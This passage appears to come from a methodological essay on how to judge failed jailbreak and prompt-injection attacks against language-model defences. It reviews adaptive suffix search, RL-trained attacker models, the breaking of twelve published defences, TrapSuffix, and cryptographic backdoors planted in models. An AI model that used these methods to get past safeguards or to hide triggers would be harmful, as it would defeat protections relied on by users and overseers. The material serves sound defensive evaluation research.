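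*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) raised the success rate to 100% on a set of 50 requests. Part of the increase may come from the requests and judge, which differed from those in the earlier tests. The method combines a hand-written prompt template with random search, which needs no gradients. The search changes a few neighbouring tokens in a 25-token suffix and keeps the change if it makes a chosen first word of the reply more likely.

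| Attack on R2D2 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Standard template | 8% |
| Standard template with random search | 12% |
| Template containing an example to imitate | 90% |
| Template containing an example, with random search | 100% |

Most of the improvement came from the new template. With the standard template, random search did little, even when it started from suffixes that had worked on easier requests. R2D2's training had taught it to refuse prompts made up of a request and an adversarial suffix, so the researchers used a template that avoided that pattern.

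This proves that R2D2 is vulnerable, but not that GCG missed solutions it could have found. GCG could only change a short suffix after the request, and the successful prompts contained a long template that GCG couldn't have written. R2D2 may have few solutions in the space that GCG searched. If so, its developers made it robust to one form of attack, and GCG's low success rate is misleading only if someone takes it to cover every form.

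The results for Llama-2-Chat-7B give clearer evidence of a failed search. The standard template alone succeeded for none of the 50 requests, and adding random search raised this to about half. When the search for a difficult request started from a suffix that had worked on an easier one, the rate reached 100%. The template and suffix length were unchanged, so both searches could reach the same inputs. All 50 requests therefore had a solution, and random search from the default starting point had a power of about 50%.

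That figure relies on GPT-4 as the judge and counts only replies that it gave the highest harmfulness score. Andriushchenko and colleagues also read the replies and found that false positives were common only on Claude 2.1, at about 20%.

The starting point also mattered in the checkpoint audit and in the 2023 trigger contest, where the winning team's search was much faster when it started from a known trigger. A failed attack may therefore benefit more from a better starting point than from more steps. But a starting point that helps on one model can be useless on another. Reusing successful suffixes doubled the success rate on Llama 2 but barely changed it on R2D2, while the template that broke R2D2 worked less well on Llama 2.

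### Re-evaluating twelve defences

Many published defences had faced even weaker tests than these, such as a fixed list of known attack prompts, which involves no search. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences with methods that repeatedly propose inputs, score the results and use the scores to choose the next inputs. For each defence, they picked the method they thought most likely to work. One method used reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker. Another used a language model to modify promising inputs, as a genetic algorithm does. They used a gradient attack on one defence.

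| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text to set it apart from the user's instructions | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 100% |
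| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Check text with a separate detector | over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Checks text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the input disrupts a secret task | over 80% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 95% |

The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's rate was 2% on a set of fixed attacks, and fixed attacks in the same benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The rates in the table aren't comparable across defences, because the researchers mostly followed each defence's own evaluation. For Data Sentinel, the figure is the model's accuracy on the task that the attacker wanted it to perform.

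An attack can succeed more often when the attacker knows how the defence works. Against MELON, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without this knowledge. The rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew exactly how MELON worked and could write text that had different effects in MELON's two runs.

As with R2D2, the new attacks often had more freedom than the old ones. For example, StruQ's developers had tested it with GCG suffixes, while the new attack placed readable text before the data. That attack's success shows that StruQ has solutions of this kind, but not that GCG had missed a suffix. The checkpoint audit found working suffixes on models defended with StruQ, which shows that GCG had missed some.

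Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest for people, with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each of its 40 challenges combined a model, a defence and a task in which the participant had to hijack an AI agent by writing text that one of the agent's tools would return. Participants could watch the agent's actions and try again, and between them they beat every challenge.

On a selected set of scenarios, the participants together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Every target in that set was therefore solvable, so 69% directly measures the search attack's power there, and whenever the search failed, it had missed a solution that existed.

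A challenge counted as beaten if any one participant succeeded, so the human result combines the efforts of hundreds of people. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a typical person is better than the program. But an evaluator needs only one human success to know that a target is solvable.

### An attempt at a standard attack

Designing a new attack for every defence takes a lot of work. For image classifiers, researchers often use AutoAttack, a ready-made collection of attacks, as a common minimum test. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, June 2026) proposed an attack to play the same role for jailbreaks.

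Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO) trains a language model, the attacker, to write short prompts. The target model answers them, and a judge scores how harmful the answers are. IHO then trains the attacker to prefer higher-scoring prompts over lower-scoring ones, and repeats the process with the improved attacker. It needs only the target's replies, so it also works on closed models with separate detectors.

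The researchers trained IHO on 60 harmful requests and tested it on those and on 40 others. They compared it with six existing attacks, allowing 512 replies per request. The table gives results for the 60 training requests on Llama-3-8B, with and without added defences.

| Target | IHO | Best existing attack | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 73% | 73% | 53% |
| Circuit Breakers | 62% | 32% | 0% |
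| Latent adversarial training | 55% | 22% | 10% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 57% | 42% | 2% |

IHO's advantage over earlier attacks was largest on the defended models, where results from those earlier attacks would have been most misleading. Circuit Breakers, for example, would have seemed completely robust if tested only with GCG.

However, IHO's own failures are ambiguous. It failed on 38% of the training requests against Circuit Breakers, a defence on which Nasr and colleagues reported 100% success. Their result doesn't prove that the remaining requests have solutions, because they used different requests and a different judge, but it gives a strong reason to suspect so.

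Limbach and colleagues don't appear to have checked IHO on known-solvable targets. They list six properties of a good attack, including low cost, transfer to other models, little manual work, continued improvement with more computation, and seriously harmful replies. None of the six requires the attack to find solutions that are known to exist.

One of their experiments provides a partial check. They attacked GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model, with one IHO attacker trained on that model and another trained on the open model Qwen-2.5-32B. The attacker trained on GLM succeeded on 85% of requests, and the one trained on Qwen succeeded on 92.5%. If the judge was right, at least 92.5% of the requests were solvable, so the attacker trained on GLM had a power of at most 92% (85/92.5) on them. The researchers suspect that Qwen's weaker defences gave its attacker more successes to learn from.

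The same dependence on early successes would make the rare-token test a poor choice for IHO. The attacker learns by comparing better prompts with worse ones. If only one input in a million produced the target token and the rest earned no credit, almost no training round would contain a good example. Requests that people or other attacks have already solved would be a better test, because replies to them can earn partial credit.

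The judge is another source of doubt, because IHO trains its attacker to get high scores from it, and the attacker may learn to exploit its mistakes. One of the researchers therefore labelled a sample of replies without knowing which attack or defence had produced them. The judge had overestimated success rates by up to 213%, so in the worst case the reported rate was about three times the corrected one. After the correction, IHO still did much better than the untrained version of its attacker.

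The correction assumes that the judge's mistakes on different replies are independent. If a fraction p of the replies approved by the judge are truly harmful, and the judge approved K replies to a request, the estimated chance that at least one is truly harmful is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.3 and K = 5, this is 83%. But a judge may make the same mistake on all five replies, for instance if they share a misleading opening. The request then looks solved although it isn't. A person can tell whether a given request is solved by reading the approved replies.

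Even a widely accepted standard attack would sometimes fail without showing whether the model was robust or the attack was too weak. AutoAttack is the standard attack for images, and the defence Ensemble Everything Everywhere withstood it, but an attack designed for that defence later broke it.

### Failures that nobody has overturned

In each of these cases, one attack failed where another attempt succeeded. If every later attempt fails too, it remains unclear whether the original attack missed a solution or none existed. This creates a selection effect, because the only failures anyone can explain are those that turn out to be failures of search.

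Suppose 100 defences survive their first evaluation and researchers later break 30 of them. Nobody has proved the other 70 robust, and the record would look the same whether they were all robust or all vulnerable. Every settled case is a vulnerable defence, because a failed attack can't prove that a defence is robust. An exact verifier could prove this, but such verifiers can't handle language models.

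Nasr and colleagues chose 12 defences that cover a range of techniques, so breaking most of them is strong evidence that the usual evaluations are unreliable. But the 12 weren't a random sample, so nobody can calculate from them what share of all defences is vulnerable. Researchers who try to break a defence and fail may also never publish the attempt.

Some models go untested for reasons unrelated to their robustness. Limbach and colleagues first planned to attack OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, even though it had given them a grant for this kind of research. They left out Anthropic's models for similar reasons. The absence of a successful IHO attack on those models is therefore not evidence that they are robust.

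Some failures are also ambiguous on defences that researchers have broken. PIGuard withstood 29% of the automated attacks, and even the best result against SecAlign left 4% of the prompts unsolved. Success on the other prompts makes it more plausible that the unsolved ones have solutions too, but the defence may work on those prompts.

An evaluator can use overturned failures as a test set for the next attack, since each is a target with a known solution. The pass rate on such a set will probably be too high, like the normalised success rate that Jones and colleagues used for ARCA, because the set leaves out every target whose solutions nobody has found.

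## What passing or failing a test establishes

Testing an attack on targets known to be solvable gives an evaluator a pass rate. The conclusions the evaluator can draw depend on both this rate and how the attack did on the real target.

| Known-solvable targets | Real target | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Attack fails | Attack fails | No evidence about the model, because the attack may be too weak |
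| Attack passes | Attack fails | Some evidence of robustness, if the attack is about as powerful on the real target |
| Either result | Attack succeeds | The model is vulnerable |

In the top row, the evaluator can't conclude that the model is vulnerable. An attack that tries one random input and stops will fail almost any test, and it would also fail on a perfectly robust model. The evaluator should return to the estimate of robustness they held before running the attack.

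A failed test counts against the attack only if a solution lies in the attack's search space, the attack runs with its usual budget and settings, and the task isn't much harder than the real one.

Zimmermann and colleagues call passing their test a necessary condition for a sound evaluation. Passing isn't sufficient, partly because the test covers only a sample of cases. An attack that solves 20 of 20 test cases has, with 95% confidence, a power of at least 86% on cases of that kind. The evaluator still has to argue that the real target is a case of that kind.

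Doubt about that step can easily outweigh the pass rate. Let s be the pass rate, t the probability that the attack's power carries over to the real target, and w its power if it doesn't. The probability that the attack misses an existing solution is

P(miss) = t(1 − s) + (1 − t)(1 − w)

With s = 0.95, t = 0.7 and w = 0.1, this is 0.305, so a failed attack multiplies the odds of robustness by 3.3. The factor would be 20 if the evaluator were certain that the attack's power carries over to the real target. Raising the pass rate s to 100% increases the factor only from 3.3 to 3.7, while raising t to 0.9 increases it to 7.4. Once an attack passes most of its tests, the evaluator gains more from choosing test targets that resemble the real one than from raising the pass rate further.

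### Planted and natural solutions

Planted solutions can be more common than natural ones, or easier or harder to reach. Researchers in two older fields have compared planted problems with natural ones.

In a satisfiability problem, a program has to set variables to true or false so that every condition, called a clause, holds. A typical clause lists three variables with a value for each, and it holds if at least one variable has its listed value. Fast solvers can miss solutions, so here too a failed search doesn't prove that there is none. A slower, exhaustive solver can determine whether a solution exists, but only for smaller problems.

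*Hiding Satisfying Assignments* (Achlioptas, Jia and Moore, 2004) examines an obvious way to guarantee a solution. The evaluator picks a solution A, draws clauses at random and discards any that A violates. Suppose A sets every variable to true. Three variables allow eight possible clauses, and A violates only the one that lists false three times. The other seven list true 12 times and false 9 times. A solver that sets each variable to the value listed for it most often will therefore tend toward A.

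Achlioptas and colleagues removed this bias by also discarding clauses that the opposite of A violates. The six remaining clauses name true and false 9 times each. In general, if an assignment agrees with A on a share α of the variables, it satisfies a random clause with probability

1 − (1 − α³)/7  with one hidden solution
1 − (1 − α³ − (1 − α)³)/6  with two opposite hidden solutions

A random starting point has α close to 0.5, where both formulas give 7/8. From there, a small step toward A raises the probability if there is one hidden solution, but a small step in either direction makes almost no difference if there are two.

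The solver zChaff needed 100 to 100,000 times fewer decisions on formulas with one hidden solution than on formulas with two. Another solver, WalkSAT, took about as long on formulas with two hidden solutions as on ordinary random formulas, at densities where the ordinary ones still have solutions. But for a third solver, Satz, formulas with one hidden solution were about as hard as the others. Satz always tries false first, even when the clauses favour true, so their bias toward the hidden solution didn't help it. Planting a solution can therefore make a test much too easy for one search method without changing its difficulty for another.

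Planted triggers in language models can have a similar effect, as in the 2023 contest where known triggers helped the search find others. A trigger has no obvious opposite that would cancel this effect.

The other comparison comes from fuzzing, which looks for software bugs by running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Developers test fuzzers on programs with injected bugs. A typical one crashes the program only if four bytes of the input match a particular constant, which happens about once in 4.3 billion random guesses.

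Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs, using more than 80 years of processor time. In one set of experiments, the fuzzer AFL found 15 of 861 injected bugs. When the researchers gave it a list of constants copied from the program, it found 655. The programs also contained 50 known bugs that their developers had made by accident, and no fuzzer found any of them.

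Bundt and colleagues suggest that location explains much of the difference. The injection tool mostly places bugs in code that a sample input has reached, so the bugs lie close to the paths that fuzzers explore first. Detection may also explain some of the difference, because the researchers ran the programs without the memory checkers that turn subtle errors into crashes.

A search can exploit the way someone built a test. The list of constants raised AFL's score more than fortyfold, but it helps only with bugs that depend on matching a constant. The researchers had also made some injected bugs harder by requiring three input values to satisfy an equation, but several fuzzers set two of the values to 0 or 1, which reduced the equation to a simple match.

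Jailbreak attacks can overfit to the request used to develop them. In one experiment, *Claudini* developed attacks on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that screens messages, using a single harmful request, and then tried them on 40 other harmful requests. The attack with the lowest loss on the original request, 0.01, succeeded on 30% of the new ones, while an agent-written attack with a loss of 0.30 succeeded on 75%.

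Planted targets don't always mislead. For example, attacks that AI agents developed on random strings carried over to prompt injection. But evaluators need to check whether results carry over for each kind of test, and the most convincing check uses natural solutions found by other means.

### Solutions that no efficient search can find

An attack can fail because no solution exists, because the search is weak, or because a solution exists but no efficient search can find it.

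*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how someone who trains a classifier for a client could hide such a solution. The method uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a public key. The sabotaged model checks whether part of its input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the model gives the output the saboteur chose. Otherwise, it behaves like the original model.

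The saboteur can turn any input into a signed one by changing it slightly, so every input has an adversarial example. Anyone else, if they can only query the model, would have to forge a signature to find one. With a typical signature scheme, the best known forgery methods would take around 2^128 operations (about 3 × 10^38).

Someone who can read the weights might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to hide a backdoor in a simpler kind of model, built on random features of the input, even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The saboteur tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Both results rely on standard cryptographic assumptions, which most experts believe but nobody has proved.

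In 2024, Draguns and colleagues applied the idea to language models. They built cryptographic functions into a transformer, the type of network behind these models, so that even someone with all the weights can't feasibly find an input that triggers the backdoor. They don't claim that an inspector would fail to notice the added functions.

Every efficient attack has power close to zero against a backdoor like this, whatever its pass rate on other targets. A cryptographic trigger would also be useless as a known-solvable test, because strong and weak attacks would all fail.

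Whether a model with a secret-key backdoor counts as robust depends on the claim. It can't meet a worst-case guarantee, which requires that no solution exists. Whoever holds the key can use the backdoor, and the key might leak. But the backdoor adds almost no risk from attackers who don't have the key. People rely on encrypted files for the same reason, even though a key can open them.

We can't extend this reasoning to an ordinary model just because current attacks fail on it. Cryptographers rely on a few precisely defined problems that experts have tried to solve for decades. Nobody has a comparable argument that jailbreaks are hard to find on a safety-trained model, and GCG found many that earlier attacks had missed. An attacker can also skip the search if someone with better access has already shared a solution.

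A claim about realistic attackers should state what those attackers know, how much computation they have and which attacks exist at the time. Such a claim can be useful even if it isn't a worst-case guarantee. A company may reasonably care more about what outsiders can find this year than about whether a solution exists somewhere among 10^90 inputs.

### Errors outside the search

Known-solvable tests mostly check the search, so an attack can pass them and still fail because of its settings or the judge. The binarization test missed an evaluation that moved images away from the wrong class. The rare-token test and the random-string task don't use a judge, so a perfect score on them doesn't show whether the judge in the real evaluation recognises a jailbreak.

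A stopping rule can cause the same problem. AutoDAN, an attack that evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, stops when a reply contains no refusal phrase. In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer certain suffixes with harmless replies that contain no refusal phrase. On two of the three defended models, every reply that AutoDAN counted as a success was harmless, and on the third 96% were. In these cases AutoDAN had stopped before finding a jailbreak, and a test on exact tokens would not have revealed the problem.

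Evaluators can catch many of these errors by taking a jailbreak that is known to work and running it through the whole procedure, with the same prompt format, stopping rule and judge. If the procedure doesn't record a success, something other than the search is at fault. Evaluators should also give the judge harmless replies, to see how often it wrongly counts them as successful jailbreaks.

### The case of TrapSuffix

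TrapSuffix is a hard case for an evaluator because it is designed to make the loss misleading. It uses 100 rare strings as traps and fine-tunes a small add-on to the model's weights. The training makes both the loss and the gradient favor suffixes that contain a trap over other suffixes. It also makes the model less likely to comply when a trap is present.

An attack that follows the loss should then either get stuck on a suffix that doesn't work or find a working one that is easy to recognise because it contains a trap. The first outcome resembles obfuscated gradients, where the loss becomes a poor guide but solutions may still exist.

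With the defense, the average success rate over five attacks and three models fell from 53% to about 1%. (The paper's abstract gives "below 0.01%", apparently a misreading of the fraction 0.01 as a percentage.) But Du and colleagues count a jailbreak as a success only if its suffix contains no trap. The attacks produced 124 jailbreaks in about 1,500 attempts, and 109 of those jailbreaks contained a trap. Under the usual definition, which counts jailbreaks with traps too, the success rate was about 8%. The Transfer attack jailbroke the defended models in 91 of about 300 attempts. If the judge was right, the defended models have solutions, although most of the known ones contain traps.

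The developers also tested an attacker who knows all the traps and avoids them. They ran GCG this way on the defended Qwen-2.5-7B with three budgets.

| Steps | Average loss | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.19 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 1.07 | 0% |
| 4,000 | 0.95 | 0% |

Du and colleagues conclude that more steps mainly add computation. However, the loss fell by about 0.12 each time the budget doubled, with no sign of levelling off. Pintor and colleagues treat a loss that is still falling as a warning that the attack stopped too early.

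The budgets are also smaller than they look. The paper's GCG settings test 64 candidates per step instead of the usual 512. If the researchers kept the setting at 64, a run of 4,000 steps tests 256,000 candidates, which is the standard GCG budget.

They don't report how many requests they used in this experiment. In a related one, where the attacker knew between 20% and 100% of the traps, they used 25 requests and the attack again never succeeded. Zero successes in 25 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 11%. Even without the defence, GCG succeeded on only 4 of 25 requests. If the defence had no effect, a gap as large as the one between 4 successes and 0 would still appear by chance about 11% of the time.

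Several other comparisons serve as controls:

- GCG with 500 steps succeeded on 28 of 100 requests on the undefended Qwen model, and on at most 4 on the defended one even if jailbreaks with traps count. The drop is too large to be chance, but it would look the same whether the defence had removed solutions or hidden them.
- The attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues, which uses no gradients, fell from about 85% to 5% across the three models, again including jailbreaks with traps. Du and colleagues limited it to five iterations, so most of its original success probably came from its hand-written template. This is the best evidence that the defence removed some solutions.
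- Suffixes that Transfer had found on the undefended models no longer worked on the defended ones. Those particular solutions are gone, but fine-tuning may have created others.
- Removing one or two of the four trap-related parts of the training left GCG's success rate at 0% on 25 requests. Du and colleagues infer that the parts work together. The test may also have been too weak to tell the versions apart, and they don't report a version without any of the four parts.

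None of these controls measures GCG's power on the defended model, meaning how often it finds a solution when one exists. That power may have been low even without the defense. On the undefended Qwen model, Transfer succeeded on 89% of requests and GCG on 28%. If GCG could have tried the same suffixes as Transfer, it found a solution for at most 31% (28/89) of the requests that had one.

A known-solvable test could measure GCG's power directly. Harmless targets such as random strings wouldn't be enough, because the trap training distorts the loss for harmful requests and may leave it unchanged for others. Zimmermann and colleagues advise developers of unusual defences to design their own tests. For this defence, the planted solutions should involve harmful requests, as the traps do.

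An evaluator could train a model to begin its reply affirmatively whenever the suffix contains two tokens from a secret list that includes no traps. Qwen's vocabulary has roughly 150,000 tokens, so with a list of 11, about one in a million random 20-token suffixes would be a solution, the same rate as in the rare-token test. The evaluator would plant this behaviour in two copies of the model, one with the trap training and one without, and check that it works in both. The evaluator would then run GCG on both copies with the same budget and the traps banned.

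| Without trap training | With trap training | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| GCG finds the solutions | GCG finds the solutions | The loss still leads to solutions of this kind, so the reported 0% is some evidence of robustness |
| GCG finds the solutions | GCG misses them | The defence hides solutions, so the 0% is not evidence of robustness |
| GCG misses them | GCG misses them | The test is too hard or GCG is too weak, and the evaluator learns nothing about the defence |

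Planting solutions can make a search easier, and using two copies also reduces this problem because any such help should be in both. The evaluator should also run random search to confirm that the planted solutions are as rare as intended.

A search for natural solutions would be a useful second check. The add-on's strength can be set anywhere from zero to full, so an evaluator could start with a suffix that works on the undefended model and adjust it while raising the strength, much as Yang and colleagues did with blended weights. Any trap-free suffix that works at full strength would be a solution that GCG missed.

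### Reporting a failed attack

A report of a failed attack should let readers judge how likely the attack was to find a solution. It should include:

- the search space, including the number and position of free tokens and any tokens that the attacker may not use
- the number of targets and the number of failures, with every jailbreak counted, even those that the developer can trace or block afterwards
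- the number of candidates, restarts and replies per target, and a plot of the loss and success rate against the budget
- results for the same attack on the undefended model, with the same targets and budget
- the pass rate on known-solvable targets that nobody used to tune the attack, preferably on the defended model itself, together with the random-search baseline and the method used to establish that solutions exist
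- the judge's error rates in both directions, and the result of sending a known jailbreak through the whole procedure
- the attacker's knowledge of the defence, and the effort spent on adapting the attack to it

For the last item, *Claudini* proposes that a defence should at least withstand attacks that AI agents develop against it.

As an invented example, suppose GCG finds no working suffix for any of 100 requests, with 20 free tokens and 256,000 candidates per request. On a copy of the same defended model with planted solutions, GCG succeeds on 92 of 100 requests (95% interval 85% to 96%), and random search succeeds on 23. If GCG finds natural solutions as easily as planted ones, each failure on the original model multiplies the odds that the request has no solution by about 12.
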